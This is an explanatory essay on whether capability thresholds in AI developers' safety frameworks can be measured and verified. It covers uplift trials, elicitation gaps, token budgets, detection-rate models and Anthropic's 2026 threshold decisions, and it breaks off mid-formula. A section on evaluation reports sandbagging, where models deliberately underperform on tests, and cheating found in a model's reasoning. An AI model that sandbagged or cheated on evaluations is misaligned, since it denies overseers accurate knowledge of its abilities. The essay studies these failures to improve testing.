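# Whether capability thresholds in if-then commitments can be measured and verified

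## What an if-then commitment asks of a test

An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to have stated precautions in place if an AI model has a stated dangerous capability, and to delay development or release if the precautions are not ready. The promise covers models that may not exist yet. AI companies have made such commitments voluntarily since 2023, in published documents known as safety frameworks, and a regulator could in principle impose them. The level of ability that triggers the precautions is the capability threshold. Developers check whether a model has reached it by running dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm.

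The idea took shape in 2023, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, worked on it with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) was an early public statement of it. Anthropic published the first company framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in 2024. By 2026, 11 companies had followed Anthropic's lead, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

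If-then commitments appeal partly because people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can make the same one. Those who expect danger soon expect to need the precautions soon, while those who think the worry is overblown expect to do little beyond some testing. METR made this argument in 2023, adding in parentheses the condition that the evaluations are accurate enough.

Karnofsky has a stake in the matter. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is the president of Anthropic, and in his October 2023 post *We're Not Ready* he disclosed the marriage and a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband to work on the company's AI* that he joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. His writing from 2024 is still the best place to start, because he defined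 what would count as reaching a threshold more exactly than the companies had and was open about the weak points.

### A worked example

Karnofsky's September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, is built around a single example. The "if" is a model that can advise a malicious person, interactively, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. He calls this ability a tripwire. In his notes, he suggests that the person would probably have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and that a substantial chance might mean more than 10 percent. He leaves "catastrophic" undefined but offers the Covid-19 pandemic, with its estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as one point of reference.

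The "then" has two parts. The developer may release such a model only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined user from getting the advice out of it. It may also store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Either part is little use without the other. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks, that get round the refusals, and anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals with some further training. A developer that cannot take both precautions should not release the model, or even keep it, until it can. In practice, the developer would probably have to pause development once there are signs that the threshold is near.

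Karnofsky's threshold describes a person's odds of success, which are not the same as any score on a test of the model. Measuring those odds directly would take many people. If the true chance were exactly 10 percent, 20 independent attempts would all fail about one time in eight, and the experimenters would wrongly conclude that the model was safe. They would need 29 failures in a row to reject a 10 percent chance at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At $50,000 each, those attempts would cost about $1.45 million, not including a comparison group.

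The 10 percent is also an absolute chance, whereas the companies mostly described an increase in risk. Anthropic's first policy referred to a substantial rise in risk over what search engines and textbooks already allow, and Google DeepMind's framework to "significantly enabling" a non-expert compared with other means. A model that raised a novice's chance from 1 percent to 5 percent would multiply the risk by five, which could meet the companies' kind of threshold but would fall short of Karnofsky's. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) complained mildly that the companies' wording left a lot of room for interpretation in choosing a test.

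### From the ideal experiment to the question set

In principle, an experiment could settle the question by recruiting determined, reasonably talented people with no relevant expertise and asking them to make and release a particular weapon, one of the easiest that would do enough damage to count. They would have moderate amounts of time and money, basic equipment, textbooks, search engines, and the AI model. A control group would attempt the same task without the model. The first group's success rate would measure the absolute odds of success, and the gap between the groups would measure how much the model increases them. Nobody can run this experiment, most obviously because a success would be an attack. Recruiting people and letting them try could also take a long time.

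Researchers can test novices in a laboratory against a control group, using a harmless substitute for the weapon. An experiment like this, which compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help, is called an uplift trial. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky suggests using a pathogen that does not spread between humans but presents similar technical problems, or a set of shortened exercises that match the hardest steps. A major advantage of uplift trials is that participants must complete the task, so a clear explanation from the model does not count as success if the novice then ruins the culture.

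But this trial answers only part of the original question. Someone who completes separate exercises in a laboratory that other people have stocked has not shown that they could obtain the materials, combine the steps and avoid detection. The trial is too easy in that respect, but it may also be too hard, because a volunteer with a few weeks to spare may give up where a committed attacker would continue. No one knows how far these errors cancel out. Even this limited trial is expensive and slow, and most evaluators did not run one in 2024.

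In another design, a human expert stands in for a future model and advises novices over a chat service such as Slack, while a control group works without the expert. This gives no evidence about any particular model, but it shows where novices get stuck and when advice helps them recover. Evaluators can then turn the transcripts into quick automated tests. They might show a model a participant's photograph of a project in trouble and see whether it finds the fault that the expert found. Karnofsky briefly mentions that the study would also test the belief on which the whole commitment rests, that remote expert advice could get a novice through the work. If novices fail even with a real expert's help, the threshold describes a smaller danger than its authors supposed.

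The easiest tests to run are sets of questions about biology and chemistry. Evaluators can run them quickly on every new model, and by 2024 most tests were of this kind. Google's evaluators gave Gemini 1.5 multiple-choice questions on biological, radiological and nuclear topics. Anthropic asked Claude 3 technical questions, and also compared people who answered harmful biological questions with the model's help against people who had only internet search. Anthropic believed the model's help gave a minor gain in accuracy.

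The method relies on the fact that answering a question is far easier than coaching a beginner through months of laboratory work. A model that fails the easy task would very likely fail the hard one. A pass is much less informative, since a good textbook also contains the right answers. Anthropic therefore set the bar low on purpose for Claude 3. If the model had passed, Anthropic would have consulted experts and read through the transcripts at length before deciding whether it was dangerous.

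So question sets can reassure only while models do badly on them. Karnofsky anticipated this problem in December 2024 and proposed that every threshold should have a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For the weapons example, the model would have to guide an amateur through the whole of a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A test that was easier to run would be justified if its designer could show that any model able to pass the limit eval could also pass the easier test. A model that passed the limit eval might still be no help in a real attack. But there would be no better practical test left, and Karnofsky thought the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model had reached the threshold, and act on it. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly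 and easily, which supports his concern about easy tests.

### Elicitation, memorised answers and the safety buffer

A score depends on the tester as well as on the model. The same model may fail a task with one prompt and manage it with another, or with access to software tools, or after some extra training. Elicitation means getting a model's best performance in a test, and under-elicitation means getting less than the model can do. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky advises using researchers who are practised at getting strong results on the tasks in question, and giving them time and resources. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI committed to testing versions of its models that it had specially trained for the misuse at issue, with no safeguards in place. Anthropic explained that such testing is needed because a criminal who stole the model could modify it in the same way. Developers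 can under-elicit a model without meaning to. When Claude 3 Opus did worse than an older model on some tests of biological design, Anthropic suspected that its own evaluators had under-elicited it. Anthropic also acknowledged in its first policy that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do.

Memorised answers cause the opposite error. A model trained on the test questions, or on similar ones, can answer them correctly but fail as soon as the task changes. Test designers therefore try to keep questions and solutions off the public web. This makes verification harder, because outsiders who cannot see the questions cannot judge whether they were hard enough or tested the right things.

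Evaluators mostly measure something easier than the threshold, and a model can improve between tests, so a commitment can include a safety buffer that triggers the precautions when results suggest the threshold is near. Anthropic's 2023 policy put numbers on this buffer. The company would test its models at every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of the scale of training, and aimed to have the tests trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute that worried it. A model that narrowly missed the trigger at one test could then grow fourfold before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 below the danger level, which left a margin for the time evaluators needed to run the tests.

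This design is sensible, but it assumes that a sixfold increase in training can be related to a novice's chance of making a weapon, which is what the threshold concerns. To judge whether the buffer is wide enough, a developer has to know how much the extra training raises that chance, and only the slow and expensive trials could show this. A developer also can't make the buffer enormous, because it would then impose costly precautions on models that pose no threat. METR had already warned in 2023 that evaluators might not manage to build measures that catch the early signs of danger without constantly raising false alarms.

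Checking the precautions raises a similar problem. To test whether users can extract the forbidden advice, a developer can have a "red team" try, and accept the safeguards only if the team fails. The team's failure is stronger evidence if it is skilled and has had plenty of time. The security of the weights is even harder to grade, because a single weakness can defeat many strong protections. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both drew on guidelines from the research organisation RAND that set out the protection needed against different kinds of attacker.

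Karnofsky wrote in the Carnegie Endowment primer that it will probably never be possible to rule out fully that a given model has a threshold capability, because the tests may have missed something and developers keep finding ways to improve a model after its initial training. He accepted that people who think the risks of AI are huge and imminent would probably not find the framework cautious enough.

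*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI* (2024) argues for adopting frameworks before the open questions are settled. It compares the early frameworks to the first release of a software product, which has little justification behind it and is constantly open to revision. It lists questions that still had no solid answers, including how much a model could help each type of attacker with each type of weapon, and how to tell which models could provide that help. Firm answers might arrive only once dangerous models existed, and a developer that waited for them would then be too late to prevent such models.

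That is a good reason to make the promise early, but it doesn't guarantee that the measurements will catch up, and the later drafts are not encouraging. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the threshold is a system that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. This is close to Karnofsky's example but omits its figures of 10 percent, $50,000 and six months. Anthropic adds that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a model has reached the threshold.

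An if-then commitment can still work if someone can answer three questions. Does a test show what the model can do? Does the result show that the model has reached the threshold? Can an outsider confirm both that answer and the precautions that should follow from it?

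## Whether testing can rule a capability out

A developer that leaves its precautions unchanged because a model failed the tests treats the failure as evidence that the ability is absent. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that failures cannot justify this conclusion, however thorough the testers are.

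### Why a test gives only a lower bound

If a model completes a task without having memorised the answer, the result sets a lower bound on its ability. A model that answers 60 percent of a standard set of security questions will probably do about as well on other questions from that set. The score is less informative about real attacks, because attackers aren't limited to the problems in the set and may find approaches that the testers never tried.

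A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may not have brought it out. To tell which, the testers would need to know how close their elicitation came to the best possible, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody has a principled way to measure this. Another team might succeed with further training, better software tools or a technique that nobody has invented yet. Models also learn from what a user shows them during a conversation, so a model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task may need only a little coaching to complete the whole task.

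Testing a model on a substitute for a dangerous task leaves another gap. In their companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart note that failing the substitute rules out the dangerous task only if any model able to do the dangerous task could also do the substitute. Otherwise, a model that fails the substitute might still cause the same harm by another route. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers state and defend every such assumption, and to halt development where the defence is inadequate.

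A model's failure on a test is still evidence that it lacks the ability. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model has some ability. If the tests would detect the ability 90 percent of the time, a failure lowers that probability to about 9 percent. If they would detect it only half the time, the probability falls to 33 percent. How much a failure lowers the probability depends on how sensitive the tests are, which testers rarely know.

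### How late a warning can come

Developers also look for weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous one, and the safety buffer works only if these appear early enough. Some sequences are fairly predictable, and a model will probably learn to write simple programs before it can hide a back door in complicated ones. But Barnett and Thiergart see no way to establish the sequence in general. The dangerous ability may follow the warning sign so closely that it arrives before the next round of tests. A single improvement in training may also produce both together, and a better elicitation method could raise both at once in a model that had already been judged safe.

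A sudden jump in capability matters less when the worry is misuse, because a developer that tests the finished model can still withhold it, provided nobody steals the weights. If the worry is that the model will act against its developers, training it and using it internally may be dangerous even before release.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) worked out how the lateness of a warning depends on the tests, in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place all dangers on a single scale and spread the tests along it. A model at level y fails every test above y and may pass those below, and the testers take the highest level passed as their estimate of the danger. The sensitivity of the tests, k, is the rate at which they detect an ability per unit of the scale. If k is the same everywhere, the chance that the testers have noticed a model at level y passing a threshold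 y* is

1 − exp(−k(y − y*)).

The chance that testing detects a model crossing a capability threshold is zero at the threshold itself. With each small step beyond it, the model becomes able to pass a few more tests. The crossing goes unnoticed only if all of these tests miss it, which becomes exponentially less likely as the model advances.

If k is 2, the testers have a 63 percent chance of noticing by the time the model is half a unit past the threshold, and a 95 percent chance by 1.5 units. If k is 1, the chance is 39 percent at half a unit and doesn't reach 95 percent until three units. The average overshoot is 1/k, so it is half a unit when k is 2 and one unit when k is 1. To be 95 percent sure of a warning before the model reaches a dangerous level, the developer would have to set the trigger 1.5 units below that level if k is 2, and three units below it if k is 1.

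Testers can miss more threshold crossings when their tests are less sensitive at higher capability levels. Bova and colleagues simulated two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other, on a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5. When testers noticed the crossing, they were an average of 0.5 units late with the stronger set and 1.5 units late with the weaker one. With the weaker set, they never noticed it in just under 10 percent of cases. The researchers then cut the sensitivity of both sets to 0.1 above level 6, as might happen if evaluators ran short of hard tests. The weaker set now missed the crossing 40 percent of the time, while the stronger set still missed it only about 10 percent of the time. When the researchers moved the threshold above level 6, both sets missed the crossing more than 80 percent of the time.

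The model helps show what a developer would need to know, but its assumptions favor testing. It uses a single scale of danger, which guarantees that milder abilities come first, and Barnett and Thiergart dispute this. It also leaves out false alarms, so every positive result is correct. Finally, keeping k constant treats each test's chance of missing as independent of the others. If the testers' tools are poor, every test may miss for the same reason, and more tests will not help much.

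### How far scores move with elicitation

Barnett and Thiergart's example is dated, but it shows how far a test can underestimate a capability. In *CyberSecEval 2* (2024), researchers at Meta gave language models the source code of small programs and asked for an input that would overflow a block of memory and change a particular value. The models had to reply with only the input, with no room to reason. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 out of 1, and the researchers concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, let GPT-4 Turbo reason at length and gave it a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and an automatic check on its answers. It averaged 0.71 with one attempt and 1.00 with ten.

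Barnett and Thiergart report these figures as the share of flaws that the model exploited (5 percent, then 71, then 100), but they are average scores, and the benchmark gives half a point for a partial solution. When Glazunov and Brand reran the original test, every success was partial, and 20 attempts brought the score only to 0.20, so repetition alone does not explain the jump. Adding one sentence to the prompt, telling the model to find a flaw and exploit it, raised the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts from 0.26 to 0.72. On a second group of memory tests, after the researchers closed an unintended shortcut, the toolkit raised GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score only from 0.26 to 0.32.

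Evaluators now routinely give models tools, and much of the recent work concerns how long a model may keep working, measured in tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on its security tasks, and the security firm Irregular took a similar approach with its own tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million, a difference that could put it over a threshold. An average run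 with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10.

A test with a fixed token budget is most likely to miss a model's ability to do the hardest tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly in step with the time a skilled person would take. No model with fewer than 30 million tokens completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI also estimated that with 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed 80 percent of the time on security tasks that take a person up to about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, that limit rises to about 14 hours.

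Outside security, results are mixed. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), also largely from AISI, tested six models on five other benchmarks. They compared the usual published compute budget with a much larger one, and separately measured how much models gained from submitting more answers after the first.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain from larger budget (points) | Gain from further submissions (points) |
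|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

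Models varied widely around these averages, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The flat results also do not establish ceilings. On HealthBench, extra tokens barely raised scores, but a couple of additional answers raised them considerably, though the researchers scored that comparison differently, crediting each model's best answer. An attacker gets the same benefit only if they can tell which answer is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25.2 points when the models learned whether each one was correct, and 9.3 when they did not. A hacker can get this feedback by running an exploit, but a novice growing a culture may wait weeks for it.

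Even in security, more spending does not always help. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), scores rose with the budget on an offensive benchmark, but on a defensive one the most expensive runs were not reliably the best.

Evaluators also run out of tasks that are hard enough to show where a model's ability ends. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest of its narrow security tasks, which take a person up to 12 hours, even with only 2.5 million tokens. METR had the same problem measuring a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model succeeds in 50% of attempts. A METR researcher's personal essay, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours, with an upper confidence bound of 60 hours. Having people attempt 50 new 32-hour tasks, twice each,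 would cost more than a million dollars by the essay's estimate. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that measuring these abilities is becoming more difficult.

### Outdoing the attacker, or settling for a range

Josh Clymer's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, published by Redwood Research, argues that a developer worried about misuse needs to know only what people with access to the model could get out of it, not everything it could ever do. A red team of 100 full-time contractors would probably outnumber the lone terrorists likely to try to elicit a dangerous capability, and its members would probably be more skilled. If someone publishes a better technique, the red team can use it too. So if the team cannot elicit the capability, the terrorists probably can't either.

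Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle but doubt that testers meet the condition in practice. AISI's costs partly support this doubt. Many criminals can afford $10 an attempt, so a team that stops at 2.5 million tokens may not have tried as hard as an amateur would. Comparing testers with a state is even harder, because testers cannot find out how good a state's specialists are.

Clymer's argument also depends on conditions not changing. As techniques improve, the developer has to repeat the tests and restrict the model if the result changes. It can do this only while it controls the weights. Once the weights are public, the red team would have to outdo everyone who will ever work on the model, and Clymer concedes that a developer probably cannot find a red team that could stand in for the whole machine-learning research community. The testers also lose their main advantages if the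 weights are released or stolen, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model.

Another reply is to estimate a range of capability instead of trying to guarantee that a capability is absent. Testers would record what they achieved with a known amount of money, staff time and computing, then forecast what ten or a hundred times as much would achieve, allowing for better techniques in the years ahead. The developer would take precautions once the top of the forecast's 95 percent range crossed the threshold. The advantage is that greater uncertainty would trigger precautions sooner, whereas under a simple pass mark, careless testing makes it easier for a developer to avoid them.

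AISI's steady curves make such forecasts look feasible, but only for changes in what the testers varied, such as the budget. In AISI's illustration, the success rate rises by about 5 points with each doubling of the budget, so a forecaster would expect about 40 percent at 200 million tokens. Glazunov and Brand expected scores on the original memory test to level off around 0.50 with repeated attempts, because the models were earning only half marks. A forecast based on that curve would have been far too low for GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 0.71 on a single attempt once it had tools.

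Ranges are also widest for the strongest models, where developers most need narrow ones. If a model has an estimated horizon of 12 hours and an upper bound of 60, a developer that acts on the upper bound may restrict the model even though it falls far short of the threshold. A record of accurate forecasts would help people trust the range, but Barnett and Thiergart note that none exists and that there may be few generations of models left in which to build one. Public weights are a problem here too, because the forecast must cover every technique anyone invents for as long as copies survive.

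### When the model holds back

Both replies are weaker if the model sandbags, meaning that it deliberately underperforms in a test. Bova and colleagues list sandbagging among the things that could make tests less sensitive at high levels of danger while results at lower levels still look accurate, so testers might not notice a problem until late.

When METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, it checked for sandbagging, or strategic underperformance. An AI review of the model's written reasoning helped METR judge sandbagging unlikely and also found many cases of cheating (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). This method works only if reviewers can read and trust the reasoning. Taylor, Black and colleagues found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) that testers could not reliably tell which models were underperforming, although further training on the test tasks restored full performance.

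Further training is probably the best remedy available, but it needs examples of good work, or at least someone who can recognise it. Clymer warns that training may fail where people could neither demonstrate nor grade a model's best strategy. For example, nobody can supply examples of an attack that uses a kind of software flaw people haven't thought of yet.

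## What a laboratory trial and the companies' decisions show

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a harmless laboratory version of the ideal experiment, which nobody can run with a real weapon. In this uplift trial, the largest public one of its kind, 153 novices spent eight weeks in a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025, attempting tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus.

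The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests. The five tasks were measuring out liquids, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing the cell, DNA and virus tasks. Participants had safety training but no instruction in technique, and had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

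Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the sequence, against five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The P value was 0.759, so the trial gave no evidence that AI raised the completion rate. But with so few successes, it could easily have missed an effect. The difference is −1.4 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) ≈ 0.038,

or 3.8 points. A rough 95 percent interval therefore runs from −9 to +6 points. At the top of that range, AI would nearly double a novice's chance of success. For the AI group alone, an exact interval for the completion rate runs from about 1 to 13 percent, which includes the 10 percent in Karnofsky's example, although these exercises are much easier than making and releasing a weapon.

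The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, but the tasks proved much harder. They later calculated that the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

The intermediate results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 percent of the others (P = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers then pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison, but it does make a very large benefit from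 mid-2025 models unlikely, at least for novices using them as these participants did.

### Larger gains on a computer

Models from the same period helped novices much more when the work was entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could consult several leading models, and the others had only the internet. AI increased accuracy by a factor of about three and a half, from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The researchers summarise this as "4.16×" more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

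On a test of troubleshooting in virology, novices with AI scored 27.7 percent, novices without it 5.1 percent, and experts without AI 22.2 percent. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. AI gave no advantage on only one task set, a long virology design exercise for which the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper. Much of AI's value on the other tasks may therefore have come from finding the right information, but the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the exercise's instructions, and some models refused to help.

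So a large gain in answering questions can come with little or no measurable gain in completing laboratory work. This may be partly because laboratory technique is hard to learn from text. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In DNA assembly, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not notice such mistakes.

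The participants may also have used the models poorly. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. In the computer study, models working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices did not draw out the models' full ability. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49.2 percent, while novices with AI scored 25.3 percent. A more skilled user might therefore get more from the same model. Using it more may not be enough, since heavier users in the laboratory trial were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

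In a post for METR, Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, calls its $1.9 million cost affordable, because he estimates that one leading biology question set cost $2.9 million. Staff and time were harder to find. A team of four worked on the trial for more than a year, and companies released four new frontier models while it was running. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quick tests still predict what people can do. Companies would keep using the quick tests for each release, and would tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial showed they were too weak.

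That plan works only if a developer can reverse its decision, which it can't do once the weights are public. Righetti also warns that trials may underestimate a model's real-world effect, because novices are slow to learn how to use it and outside developers may take months to build tools around it. He therefore wants companies to have safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed.

### Precautions without proof

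In May 2025, a month before the laboratory trial began, Anthropic activated its stricter precautions against chemical and biological misuse, known as ASL-3. Its own small uplift trials had shown notable gains in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, and Zhang and colleagues report that these trials contributed to the decision. Anthropic acted because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, although it had not established that the model was dangerous.

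This is how a safety buffer should work, and Anthropic was able to take the precautions. The uncertainty was a bigger problem for its other aim of using the thresholds to persuade governments and competitors to act. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its models were in a "zone of ambiguity" on biological risk. They did well enough on quick tests that it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial, but found the results ambiguous too, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

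The same announcement introduced a new version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped Anthropic's implied promise to pause even if its competitors did not when the required precautions were not ready. The old promise already allowed Anthropic to relax its precautions if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. According to GovAI, Anthropic still commits to keeping its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. But it now treats protecting model weights against the most capable states as a recommendation for the whole industry. In place of the promise, Anthropic publishes regular risk reports, some of them externally reviewed, and a list of nonbinding safety goals.

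Karnofsky led the rewriting and had been pushing for it for about a year. He thinks the old policy worked when its demands were ambitious but achievable, as with Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks. The next level would have required protection against state-backed theft, which he thought Anthropic could not achieve in time without pausing, perhaps for years. He expected that competitors would carry on and that a pause based on ambiguous evidence would look like a false alarm.

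He also said that if Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would require it to slow down or stop, at great cost and, in his view, with little public benefit. So he felt enormous pressure to conclude that its models lacked the relevant abilities or that its precautions were on track. He did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions. GovAI lists the same incentive among Anthropic's reasons for the change.

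Critics reply that vaguer commitments leave more room for motivated reasoning, in which a company talks itself into the conclusion that suits it. A promise to pause matters most when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before it had to pause. GovAI add that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding. An actual pause would also have been a credible warning, whereas a company that reports high risk while defending a release is unlikely to get the same attention. GovAI nevertheless concluded that admitting the constraint was better than keeping a promise Anthropic would not honour.

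Karnofsky's account supports his case for change, but it also strengthens the critics' point. If the people assessing a model face great pressure to find it safe, and the tests are ambiguous, their finding that it is below the threshold deserves less trust. Weakening the required response to crossing the threshold relieves that pressure, so the company may report danger more honestly. But the company then has to do less about the danger it reports, and under either policy it still judges its own models.

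### Biology decisions in 2026

Anthropic's later decisions concern two biological and chemical thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, when it can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, when it can replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models, and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again "with some uncertainty".

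The laboratory trial has little bearing on the higher threshold, because its participants were novices following established methods. Righetti expects trials with expert teams to be much more difficult, because experts are hard to recruit and success in new research is hard to define. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination*, notes that Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5.1 rested mostly on people testing the model and finding its ideas, strategic judgement and technical guidance inadequate. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May. Human testers can examine abilities that a question set misses, but the result depends on who they are and what they count as expert work.

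In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed in his review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. But like Barnett and Thiergart, he doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

Anthropic has added protections without waiting for a model to cross CB-2. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that many decisions now fall in this grey area, and proposes warning levels based on how far a model removes particular obstacles to making a weapon. These levels would make the reasons for acting early more explicit. Evaluators would also have more boundaries to measure, and for each one they would need evidence connecting a test result to a real obstacle.

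### When AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Under the July 2026 policy, a model meets it if progress in AI capabilities is, or will soon be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work, and if AI is a plausible cause. Testing a single model can't settle this, because someone has to estimate the pace of progress, choose the right earlier period for comparison, and separate AI's contribution from that of extra computing power.

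Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5 and concluded that the model was not close to substituting for the company's researchers and did not cross the threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared a few days later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its central estimate as progress roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably accounted for most of the increase.

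Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The central estimate supports her reading, but the range extends well below two. The size of the increase also depends on the comparison period. If AI was already speeding up research by 2025, it contributed to the earlier rate, and the increase over a period without its help would be larger. METR also caution that much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations.

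In METR's November report, Kinniment and colleagues examined a related difficulty in testing research ability. Models have improved fastest on work that a computer can check, such as coding, but research also requires judgement about what is worth doing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's attempts to test this. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that models are still weak at this kind of work, but scoring it takes skilled people and depends on their own judgement.

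Even the time-horizon measurements are more reliable for the trend than for any one model. METR estimates how long each task takes a person, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for errors in those estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 24 hours could really be about 10 hours or 55. A threshold set at a particular horizon would be subject to the same uncertainty.

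### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested a measure that is easier to calculate. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that companies compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the word fragment that actually comes next at position i, its perplexity over N fragments is

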